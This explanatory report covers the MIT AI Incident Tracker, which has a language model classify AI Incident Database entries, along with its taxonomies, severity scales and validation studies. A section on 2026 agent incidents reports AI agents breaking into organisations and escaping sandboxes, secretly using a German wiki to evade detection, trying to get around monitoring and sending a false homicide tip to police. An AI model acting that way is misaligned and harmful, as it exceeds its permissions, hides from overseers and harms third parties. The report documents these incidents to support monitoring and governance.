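# The MIT AI Incident Tracker: classifying the AI Incident Database with language models

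## What the AI Incident Database collects and what it misses

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a public tool that sorts reported harms from artificial intelligence by type of risk, cause and severity. The reports come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms and near-harms run by the Responsible AI Collaborative and based mostly on news coverage. A large language model reads the reports on each event and assigns the labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page describes existing databases as having plenty of material, but structured too inconsistently to be of much use to policymakers. The engineer Simon Mylius developed the tracker to fix this.

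Mylius, a chartered engineer, came to the subject from product development and had led systems engineering teams for more than a decade, according to MIT FutureTech's profile *Simon Mylius*. During a 2025 winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, he worked on applying an engineering method of hazard analysis to advanced AI. He announced the tracker on the AIID's blog on 14 April 2025, in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), and called it a proof of concept. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, now hosts the tracker, and Arcola AI supplies the language-model pipeline. According to its page, the tracker covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026.

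The tracker was public by 14 April 2025, when the blog post linked to its working dashboards. Its own page gives no launch date. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (TIME, 19 January 2026), Booth wrote that Mylius and colleagues released the tool "in January", which is wrong if it means January 2026.

### From news report to incident

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, with help from the Partnership on AI, and it opened to the public in November 2020, according to the database's blog. He modeled it on aviation, which became safe by collecting and studying its accidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that AI companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them.

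The database's editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." that implicates an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). An allegation is enough, which is why many entry titles include the word "reportedly". Near harm covers events that could have caused harm but by chance didn't, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights without a collision. The editors record a danger that has not yet led to harm or a near miss separately, as an "issue".

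An entry starts with a report, which is a single article or document. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, and editors also search for them. An editor reviews each submission, and the database groups reports of the same event under one numbered incident. By 2024 the database held more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 source domains and credited 96 named submitters.

A single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover many events. *Incident 1633* covers 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating computers and websites themselves) took on the live internet in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing their hacking skills. The entry's four reports are the institute's own account and articles from Reuters, The Washington Post and the publication Transformer.

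Editors often have no obvious way to decide what counts as a single incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families over a period with no clear start or end. Paeth and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or one for every family. Similarly, a single fault in a chatbot or translation system can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way. The database calls such repeats "variants" if they involve the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known incident, and editors attach them to the original entry.

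Human editing is slow, but it avoids errors that an automated system makes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that processes news automatically. It is far larger than the AIID, and OECD (2025) lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI took over a dormant German programming wiki and used it as a message board. The monitor produced at least two entries for this episode. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, about three years too early. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the episode with a separate attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The AIID's editors created one incident for the wiki takeover and another for the Hugging Face attack.

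### Labelling by hand

Grouping reports produces a list of events with short descriptions, which is hard to analyse. The first attempts to add structure relied on human annotators. The best known used a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that records what kind of harm occurred, to whom, and in what setting. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators independently classified every incident, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection went through a further quality check. That version covered about 100 incidents. A later version, which separates tangible harms such as injury from intangible ones such as a violation of rights, covered 214 by 2024, when the database held more than 750.

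A second scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, records why a system failed. Annotators identify the system's purpose, the technique it used and the technical fault that led to the harm. They mark each answer as known or potential, because news stories rarely establish these details. The taxonomy covered 188 incidents in 2024. It fits only part of the database, because some incidents, such as fraud using a deepfake, involve no technical failure.

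Annotators still disagreed under both schemes. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions and examples, and Paeth and colleagues report that this narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

The larger obstacle was the volume of incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup counted 108 for the following three months, and the August 2026 roundup counted 148 for May to July, more than two thirds as many as CSET had labelled in total by 2024. The pace has since risen again. By late November 2026, incident numbers had reached at least 1846, about 228 higher than at the end of the July batch.

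Mylius said he automated the work mainly because of scale, and secondly for flexibility. A team applying a new taxonomy by hand has to reread everything, while a language model can reclassify the whole database, including material that earlier projects labelled under incompatible schemes.

### Harm that never becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database misses events that nobody reported, and a better classifier cannot add them. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, told Booth that journalists cover only some real incidents and that not all of their stories reach the database. He still regards news as one of the best public sources.

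Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that databases built on news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic or diffuse harm. Mylius and McGregor are co-authors, so this is the projects' own assessment of their material. Reporters can cover a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian the same day, but a gradual loss of privacy may never produce a single event to write about. Mylius told Booth that such harms still add up to something significant. News stories can also lack basic facts. The AI developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023, often because coverage of a scam names the platform that carried it but not the tool used to make it.

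Editors' choices also shape the record. While following reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton decided to work backwards through local coverage that had received little attention abroad. As a result, 15 of the 148 incidents in the May to July batch concern Kosovo. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021 and a failure of Google's earthquake alerts from February 2023. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a place or period. His Kosovo search reduced one bias, the neglect of local reporting, but made harm look unusually common in Kosovo.

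The companies that build AI systems could fill many of these gaps, since they hold the complaints, the bug reports and the engineering knowledge. McGregor had hoped they would share incident data, but by June 2026 he had concluded that they have a legal reason not to. A plaintiff suing for damages has to establish a harm, and if a company has written a candid account of how its product hurt someone, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand it in court. McGregor points to a case over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, with roughly two thousand other suits waiting on the outcome. He is arguing from incentives and cites no company that has given this as its reason for silence. His argument does explain why firms collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and reports of model flaws, while avoiding the words "harm" and "incident".

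Governments have long coordinated the sharing of information about software vulnerabilities, which most people regard as a common good. But a public register of AI harms looks more like a register of product defects, and it could increase the legal liability of powerful firms. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and widen the scope later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting.

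Existing laws require reports on only a small share of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act provides for reports on "serious" incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues say this term excludes many harms that would ordinarily be considered serious. The Act also gives no authority a mandate to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from 2027. Neither state requires public disclosure, so a developer can comply fully without any of the information reaching the AIID.

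### The agent incidents of 2026

Outsiders usually cannot tell how much developers know beyond what is in the public record, but a September 2026 report for the news site Axios gave a rough figure. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which the companies' models had behaved in ways an evaluator would find troubling. Examples included escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring.

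Mills, whose sources are anonymous, reports that most of the cases were not known to have caused real-world harm, but she doesn't say how many did. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, and some came from tests that companies designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one such test, which a model could solve only by breaking out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even low rates produce large totals.

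The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers publicly reported incidents well. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), compiled for the Associated Press, lists the main disclosures from July to October. Every intrusion or attempted intrusion on that list, as well as a false tip to the police, has a counterpart on the AIID's *AI agent systems* page.

| Event | Date of event | Made public (2026) | AIID incident |
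|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July | 1604 |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Not given | 30 July | 1627, 1628, 1629 |
| Meta model hacks another company | Not given | 5 August | 1649 |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May 2026 | 18 September | 1700 |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | 24 September | 1707 |
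| Agents try to hack a US Education Department website | Not given | 25 September | 1710 |
| Agents try to hack Canada's national archives website | 28 May and 9 June 2026 | 28 September | 1731 |
| Anthropic model sends a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 9 October | 1751 |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is less consistent in how it counts incidents than in which ones it covers. It lists Anthropic's three break-ins as three incidents but Google's three as one. A leak of ChatGPT users' images in 53 instances is a single incident (1799), and so is the takeover of the German wiki (1668), where researchers found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The database's *Anthropic* page lists one incident (1186) for the exposure of more than 100,000 chatbot conversations. Dividing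 the number of AIID entries by the Axios total would therefore not give a meaningful coverage rate. The page on agent systems shows no entry for the Axios total, though it displays only a selection of incidents for each company or system. Many failed escapes inside a test environment would not meet the database's definition of an incident anyway.

The dates in the table point to a more serious weakness, which is that the AIID's editors can't file an event of this kind until someone discloses it. The prime minister announced the breach of the Australian portal more than three months after it happened, and Google confirmed its model's break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), and acknowledged this only after outside researchers published their findings.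 It then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

Publication by the developer does not guarantee an entry either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a survey of company documents from 2026, found 13 separately described incidents in the system card (the safety document a developer releases with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, excluding tests meant to elicit misbehaviour. The AIID's page on agent systems shows one incident for that model. Some of the other twelve may not amount to a near harm, but the gap suggests that an incident described in a long technical document is much less likely to become an entry than one that makes headlines. The survey also cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or failed to notice.

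Even a complete list of incidents would leave their causes unclear, because news reports seldom contain the information investigators need to explain what an AI agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists this information as the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent could use.

The tracker may also lag behind the database. The total stated on its page in November 2026 was 1,600 incidents, roughly where the AIID's numbering stood at the end of July. Unless that figure is out of date, the language model had not yet labeled most of the agent incidents in the table.

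## How the language model labels an incident

The version of the tracker that Mylius described in April 2025 calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises all the reports, lists the harms they describe, and assigns a risk domain, a subdomain and three causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm.

The model rates severity in a second call, where it receives only the structured list of harms from the first. Mylius withheld the original articles because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications. As a result, any harm that the model overlooks in the first call is never rated, and any exaggeration carries over into the second.

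The tool also stores the model's short explanation for every label, which people can read when checking a doubtful one. A confidence rating records whether the reports contained enough information to classify the incident reliably.

### A deepfake fraud in Singapore

A fraud from March 2025 shows how the labels work. A scammer posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted the company's finance director on WhatsApp, and a supposed lawyer stressed that the project was confidential. The director signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom call in which deepfakes impersonated the chief executive and others. On 26 March he transferred more than US$499,000 to an account the scammers controlled, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

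The AI Incident Database's *Incident 982* covers the same kind of fraud in Singapore. It is dated 13 March, before this theft, and its only report is an article about an official warning. The model labelled the incident as fraud by malicious actors, and its cause as human, intentional and post-deployment. All of these labels also fit the theft.

### Type of risk

The domain taxonomy began as a way to organise risks that researchers had written about. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), Slattery and colleagues reviewed 74 frameworks and found that most of the 1,725 risks in them fitted into 24 subdomains. The tracker started with a version that had 23 subdomains. The AI Incident Database publishes definitions for that version, which include the examples in this table.

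| Domain | Examples of subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination (1.1); exposure to toxic content (1.2) |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring sensitive information (2.1) |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information (3.1) |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale (4.1); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (4.3) |
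| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Increased inequality and worse jobs (6.2); environmental harm (6.6) |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones (7.1); lack of capability or robustness (7.3) |

The model has to pick one domain and one subdomain, even if several apply. The Singapore case fits subdomain 4.3, fraud, better than 3.1, because 3.1 covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently and the scammers meant to deceive. Subdomain 3.1 partly fits because its definition mentions material harm from decisions based on false beliefs, and the finance director sent away his company's money because he believed the fake executives.

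Intent doesn't always determine which subdomain fits. The Pravda network, which has links to Russia's military intelligence agency, used more than 280 websites to plant disinformation in the data that AI companies train their models on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a later audit that found ten major chatbots repeating the network's claims 33% of the time. The network's campaign fits subdomain 4.1, disinformation at scale, while the chatbots' answers fit 3.1. Because the model chooses only one subdomain, a count of incidents by subdomain will leave out either the campaign or the chatbots' answers.

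Incidents involving AI agents are also hard to classify. Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons, and 7.2 covers AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. Saeri and colleagues place a harm in 4.2 if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and in 7.2 if it could equally come from misuse, accident or an AI system's own misaligned goals. They acknowledge that the two overlap. An agent that breaks into a company's computers without being told to could also fall under 7.1.

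The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests fixing this in future work by having the model score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. The model would then give the Pravda incident a high score for both disinformation and false information.

### Cause and legal risk level

The causal taxonomy consists of three labels, each with an "other" option for unclear cases:

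- **Entity** is the main cause of the risk, either a human or an AI.
- **Intent** is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing** is whether the risk arose before or after deployment, which here means use by end users and not just by developers.

The entity label identifies the main cause of an incident. Incident 982 is labeled "human" because the scammers chose the victims, wrote the story and collected the money, even though the fraud depended on AI-generated video.

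These definitions are harder to apply to agents. In Incident 1633, agents took unsanctioned actions during a test of their hacking skills. The actions could count as intentional if the agents were pursuing their assigned goal, but the testers did not intend them, and the taxonomy does not specify whose goal matters. The timing label is also hard to assign, because it depends on whether the public was already using the models under test.

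Separately, the model assigns one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Mylius lists these as unacceptable risk, high risk (which the Act regulates), limited risk (which brings lighter transparency duties) and minimal risk (which the Act leaves unregulated). For example, the Singapore fraud would plausibly count as limited risk, because the Act's specific rule on deepfakes requires people to disclose them. The legal level reveals little about harm, since criminals can use a limited-risk tool to steal a large sum, and an incident involving a high-risk hiring system may hurt nobody.

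Readers can misread the severity numbering, because 1 is the mildest rating on the tracker's scale but the most serious level, unacceptable risk, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*.

### Severity of harm

The seven domains describe types of risk, and none is specifically about death, injury, financial loss or property damage. Subdomain 4.3 includes both fraud and plagiarism, so a copied essay and the theft of half a million dollars can have the same label. Mylius expected policymakers to want information about these harms and added a separate harm severity scale.

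The original scale had ten categories. Five cover tangible harm: physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are privacy infringement, differential treatment, toxic or malicious content, harm to democratic norms, and violations of human or civil rights.

Mylius based the categories on the CSET taxonomy. Hoffmann and Frase set out the framework behind that taxonomy in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) and note that reasonable people often disagree about what counts as intangible harm. They left severity to a future version of the framework, and Mylius added severity criteria, using numbers where possible.

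Each incident gets one domain label, but the harm scale can rate several kinds of harm separately. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority's model contributed to household debt and to disproportionate accusations against immigrant families, so the tracker can rate both financial loss and differential treatment.

Saeri and colleagues adapted the rubrics of CSET and Mylius for a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. The survey's thresholds roughly indicate what the tracker's upper levels mean, though the tracker's own thresholds may differ.

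| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

These figures leave losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. The steps are also uneven, since level 3 starts at $1 million, level 4 at $100 million, and level 5 at $100 billion. The ratings can be used to rank incidents, but their average would have little meaning.

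On these thresholds, the Singapore fraud would rate no higher than 2 for financial loss. It might rate 1, because the police in Singapore and Hong Kong had traced and withheld all the money by 28 March. The Irish Examiner's *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale* says the finance officer paid out nearly $500,000 but doesn't mention the recovery, so a model given only this article would have no reason to lower its rating. The scammers also asked for another $1.4 million, which would have taken the loss into level 3, but the finance director became suspicious and alerted his bank.

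The tracker can record some of these distinctions. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses an export of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026. For each of ten harm categories, the export has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the available information. That makes 30 ratings per incident, or 44,940 for the 1,498 incidents in the export. In the Singapore case, losing the transferred money would be direct harm, and the cost of any later internal investigation could be indirect harm.

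### Why a 4 in one category differs from a 4 in another

Mylius intended the scale to compare incidents only within a category and did not claim that the same level is equivalent across categories. Saeri and colleagues give an example of a mismatch from their own rubric, which puts authoritarian lock-in (a repressive regime that nobody can remove) at the same level as more than a million deaths. They suggest that more than 100 million deaths might be a closer match.

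Gomez and colleagues point out that putting loss of life, psychological distress and political manipulation on one numbered scale treats them as comparable. How they compare depends on values, so more data would not settle it. Harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, also fit a scale with thresholds more readily than diffuse or cumulative ones.

One of the preset searches on the tracker's dashboard finds severe and catastrophic incidents involving malicious actors and sorts them by their highest score in any category. A privacy violation rated 4 therefore ranks level with physical harm rated 4. The search is a convenient way to find serious cases, but the order of the results is weak evidence of which incident was worse.

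Sorting by the highest score also understates incidents that cause several moderate harms. Gomez and colleagues used MIT's harm categories and ten incidents to test rules for escalating AI incidents to international authorities. In one incident, users of the chatbot Grok made non-consensual sexual images of people, including minors, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Another involved psychological harm to chatbot users. Both reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. The scale had no way to combine the scores, and its descriptions of severity did not fit the main harms, such as distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity.

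### What the project added later

The tracker has since gained three harm categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 categories, while the initiative's validation study, published on 30 June 2026, still used ten. The additions let the model record the central harms in the Grok and chatbot cases, but they do not provide a way to add up scores across categories. The scale still rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses from automation. A rating of 1 ("negligible") does not mean that any harm occurred, because it includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type.

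An earlier update, on 23 June 2025, replaced the 0 to 10 severity scale with the present five levels and tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions, according to the release notes, *Incident Tracker* (2025). The new version of the tool then reclassified the whole dataset, so a mixture of old and new ratings could not be mistaken for a change in the incidents themselves.

The same update introduced an assessment of national security. The model rates an incident's impact in five areas:

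- physical security and critical infrastructure
- information warfare and intelligence security
- sovereignty and government functions
- economic and technological security
- societal stability and human rights

The framework also classifies the threat by how imminent and novel it is, and by how autonomously the AI acted. It grades the effect on the main target country and identifies any other affected countries. A theft from one company, like the Singapore fraud, would presumably have minimal impact in all five areas.

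Other additions help people examine how the model interpreted an incident. One is a fishbone diagram, an engineering chart that groups possible causes of a failure along branches. For the Singapore fraud, one branch might list the company's lack of a procedure for verifying callers, since the police advised businesses to establish one. The model proposes these causes from news reports, so they are starting points for an investigation. The tool also records the AI system's main purpose, using categories adapted from the older Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy.

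The update also added fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations, which partly make up for the single-label rule. The model must still assign one subdomain to an incident like the Pravda campaign, but it can record another possible reading in these fields. The charts of incident totals do not show these alternative readings.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative now credits a company, Arcola AI, with building and running the pipeline. MIT FutureTech lists Mylius as its AI Incident Pipeline Manager and says he developed and leads the tracker. Neither organization's page states whether he has a role at Arcola AI.

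## How far the labels agree with human experts

The first evidence of the labels' quality came from informal spot-checks. In April 2025 Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a human reader would give. The gap was much wider for some incidents, and he could sometimes trace this to thin or inconsistent news reports. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on a report's wording than in those with a figure to look up.

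Mylius did not say how many incidents he had checked. The severity scale ran from 0 to 10 at the time, so a two-point error was a fifth of the range. On the present scale of 1 to 5, two points is half the range, so the 20% figure does not apply to current ratings. He advised readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative until he had done a further study.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a more structured pilot test on 30 June 2026. Its researchers chose ten incidents, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common (discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety). The rare domains are therefore heavily overrepresented, so an average over the ten incidents is a poor guide to the average over the database. In the export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 24 of 1,498 incidents (1.6%) concerned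 socioeconomic and environmental harm, compared with one of the ten in the pilot. Malicious actors accounted for 38% of the export and two of the ten pilot incidents.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and labelled each incident independently, using the same criteria and instructions as the model. They could not use outside information or anything they already knew about the event. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for each item. Their agreement before the discussion is the human baseline.

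The researchers then ran eight models three times on each incident and compared the results with the consensus labels. One was Sonnet 4, which the tracker used. The other seven were a mix of leading and cheaper models: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B; OpenAI's GPT 5.2; and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

For domain, subdomain and cause, the researchers measured exact match, the share of items on which two raters chose the same label. Severity and EU risk level are ordered scales, so for those the researchers also used quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

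### How QWK works

The formula is:

QWK = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ expected squared disagreement)

The observed figure is the squared difference between the two ratings of each item, averaged over all items. The expected figure is the average that would result if each rater kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them to items at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance.

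Suppose two raters each give nine 1s and one 3 to ten items, but place the 3 on different items. They agree on eight items, so exact match is 80%. On each of the other two, their scores differ by 2, which squares to 4, so the observed disagreement is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If their scores were paired at random, 18% of pairs would contain a 1 and a 3 (0.9 × 0.1, counted both ways), so the expected disagreement is 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. QWK is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.72, or about −0.11.

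Small changes to this example move the score a long way:

| Ratings above 1 | Exact match | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters give a 3 to the same item | 100% | 1.00 |
| One gives a 3 and the other a 2 to the same item | 90% | 0.78 |
| One gives a 3 and the other gives only 1s | 90% | 0.00 |
| Each gives a 3 to a different item | 80% | −0.11 |

When nearly all ratings are 1, QWK depends almost entirely on which incidents get the few high ratings. If both raters give only 1s, they agree completely, but QWK is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

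The tracker's severity ratings are probably lopsided in this way, because the reviewers rated each pilot incident in ten harm categories and few incidents cause all ten kinds of harm. The two reviewers' QWK for severity was only 0.31, which is usually interpreted as "fair" agreement. They may still have given most items the same rating, while disagreeing about which harms were serious or how serious they were. Each reviewer gave 100 severity ratings, but these covered only ten incidents, so one confusing set of reports could affect ten ratings.

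### What the pilot found

The reviewers agreed better on the EU risk level, with a QWK of 0.56 ("moderate"). The models did worst on this taxonomy.

| Taxonomy | Labels per rater | Models compared with the human baseline, original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several reached it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 cleared it by the most |
| EU risk level | 10 | Four of the eight had a negative QWK |
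| Cause | 30 | All eight cleared it comfortably |
| Domain | 10 | Most were close to it; only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

Four models, half of the total, had a negative QWK on EU risk level. They were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. With ten incidents, a few misplaced ratings can produce a negative score, but the fact that half the models had one makes a real weakness more likely. The researchers think the models struggled to tell the Act's levels apart. The errors didn't lean strongly in either direction. Across all models and prompts, 43% put the risk too high and 57% put it too low.

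To fix this, the researchers had Opus 4.6 read each model's explanations for its EU ratings, especially those that conflicted with the consensus. It proposed five clarifications to the prompt, which the researchers tested separately and then together. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt scored highest overall and matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

Opus 4.6's subdomain score rose from slightly below the baseline to reach it, even though the clarifications concerned only the EU risk level. The rise could be a side effect of the longer prompt or ordinary variation between runs, and a single incident could account for it.

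Opus 4.6 was also the most self-consistent model. Averaged over the five taxonomies, it gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. High self-consistency reduces random variation in the database, but a consistent model can still repeat the same mistakes.

### Is the model comparable to an expert?

On the pilot's ten incidents, the best model agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This finding is weaker than the MIT AI Risk Initiative's conclusion that classification by language model has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline".

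Ten incidents leave a very wide margin of error. If a model matches the consensus on eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true match rate is roughly 44% to 97%. With 80 matches out of 100, the interval would be about 71% to 87%. The researchers note that reclassifying one incident moves exact match by ten percentage points, and they treat gaps of one or two incidents as noise. A model could therefore be considerably worse than the experts and still appear to do as well.

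The final score is also probably too favourable, because the researchers tested the new prompt on the same ten incidents they had used to develop it and to choose the best of several prompts and models. Some of the improvement may come from wording that happens to suit those incidents.

The pilot's comparison also favors the models, because it measures them against a consensus and the humans against each other, and a consensus is easier to match than a single reviewer. If two reviewers each get a yes-or-no label right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree on 68% of items. If discussion always settles their disagreements correctly, their consensus will be right 96% of the time. A model that is right only 70% of the time will then match the consensus on about 68% of items, and so reach the human baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

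A fairer test compares the model with individual people, as if it were one more rater. Mengesha and colleagues did this for a related task, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku decided whether incidents matched a precisely worded question. On injuries from autonomous vehicles, the average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.69 between the model and a human and 0.56 between two humans. On chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. On one part of the vehicle question, whether the specified harm had occurred, the model agreed with humans less than they agreed with each other (0.51 against 0.80). Only three or four people rated each topic, and the team describes the exercise as a sanity check with negligible statistical power. The results are mildly encouraging for language-model classifiers, but the study did not test the tracker's labels.

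Reaching the human baseline on severity means little because the baseline is so low. Haiku 4.5 was among the models that exceeded it most clearly, yet its labels across the five taxonomies changed between runs about 30% of the time. Some of the disagreement may also have no right answer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites the view that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. If so, a consensus between two people is only one defensible reading, and a different pair might agree on another.

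The pilot did not test the tracker's national security ratings or the three harm categories added later. The pilot also came out before most of the 2026 disclosures about AI agents, which are hard to classify.

The researchers plan a study with more incidents and suggest using more reviewers for each one. They also intend to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents to check performance as the tracker changes, which would avoid tuning and testing on the same cases.

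### How other classifiers compare

Larger human checks exist for other systems, some of which use the same taxonomies. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 9,001 incidents from three databases, including the AIID, with the 24 MIT subdomains. On 100 incidents, the model's kappa against a human coder was 0.92 across all the labels in the study. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with it on subdomain at 0.88 to 0.90. This is the best available evidence that a current model can assign subdomains reliably. Requiring the model to support every label with a verbatim quotation may have helped. But the check used only one human coder, and two models from the same company may make the same errors. The study also had no severity scale, so it didn't test the kind of rating that is least certain in the tracker.

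RiskNet, a dataset built from news in several languages, gives a less favourable picture. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, had a language model label 2,285 incidents. Two experts then reviewed each one, with a third settling disagreements, and the experts' kappa was 0.74. The team kept a fifth of the incidents for testing five model set-ups:

- **EU risk level:** accuracy was only 50% to 54%. Training models on the expert labels barely helped.
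- **Entity (human or AI):** accuracy was 65% to 69% with prompting alone, and 80% to 82% after training.
- **Intent:** accuracy ranged from 71% to 79%.
- **Timing:** accuracy was above 91%, but the F1 score, which can expose poor performance on rare answers, never exceeded 0.58.

The result for EU risk level suggests that the weakness in the MIT pilot was real, and that the improvement from five clarifications may not hold on a larger sample. Timing supplied a third of the pilot's causal labels. Nearly all incidents occur after deployment, so a rater who always answers "post-deployment" will usually be right. This raises exact match for both people and models without testing whether they can recognise the exceptions.

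In RiskNet, the experts started from a model's labels, which may have influenced them. Another study shows how large this influence could be. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested a classifier on a list of security risks maintained by OWASP, a software security organisation. One reviewer judged 1,200 incidents, first without seeing the labels chosen by three models and again after seeing them. The reviewer disagreed with the models' consensus in 75% of cases before seeing their labels and 46% afterwards. The models' labels may have helped the reviewer correct mistakes or influenced the reviewer to repeat the models' errors, but with a single reviewer there is no way to tell. The MIT pilot was less exposed to this problem because its reviewers worked from the raw reports.

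In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged a model's decisions about which work tasks an incident involved. On 100 incidents, the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.89, higher than the model's kappa of 0.76 with their consensus.

### What labelling errors do to totals

Most people use the tracker for its totals, and errors in individual labels do not simply cancel out when added up. Suppose a model recognises 80% of fraud incidents and wrongly labels 10% of all other incidents as fraud. If 20% of incidents are fraud, the model will label 24% of incidents as fraud (16% correctly and 8% wrongly). If the true share doubles to 40%, the model will label 38% as fraud, so the labelled share rises by 14 percentage points when the true share rises by 20.

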